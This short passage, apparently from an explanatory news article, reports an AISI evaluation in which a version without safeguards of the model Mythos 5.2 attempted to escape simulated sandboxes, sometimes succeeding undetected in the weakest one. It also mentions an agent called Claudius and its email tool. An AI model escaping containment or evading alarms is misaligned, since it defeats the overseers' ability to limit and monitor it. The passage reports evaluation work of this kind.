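A model may also get out of a channel meant to contain it. No one has reported that Claudius tried to get around its email tool. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards in simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to limit what a program can reach. The model refused to attempt an escape in 64 per cent of runs. But in the weakest sandbox, 凤凰网 reports, 45 per cent of its attempts succeeded without setting off the alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.
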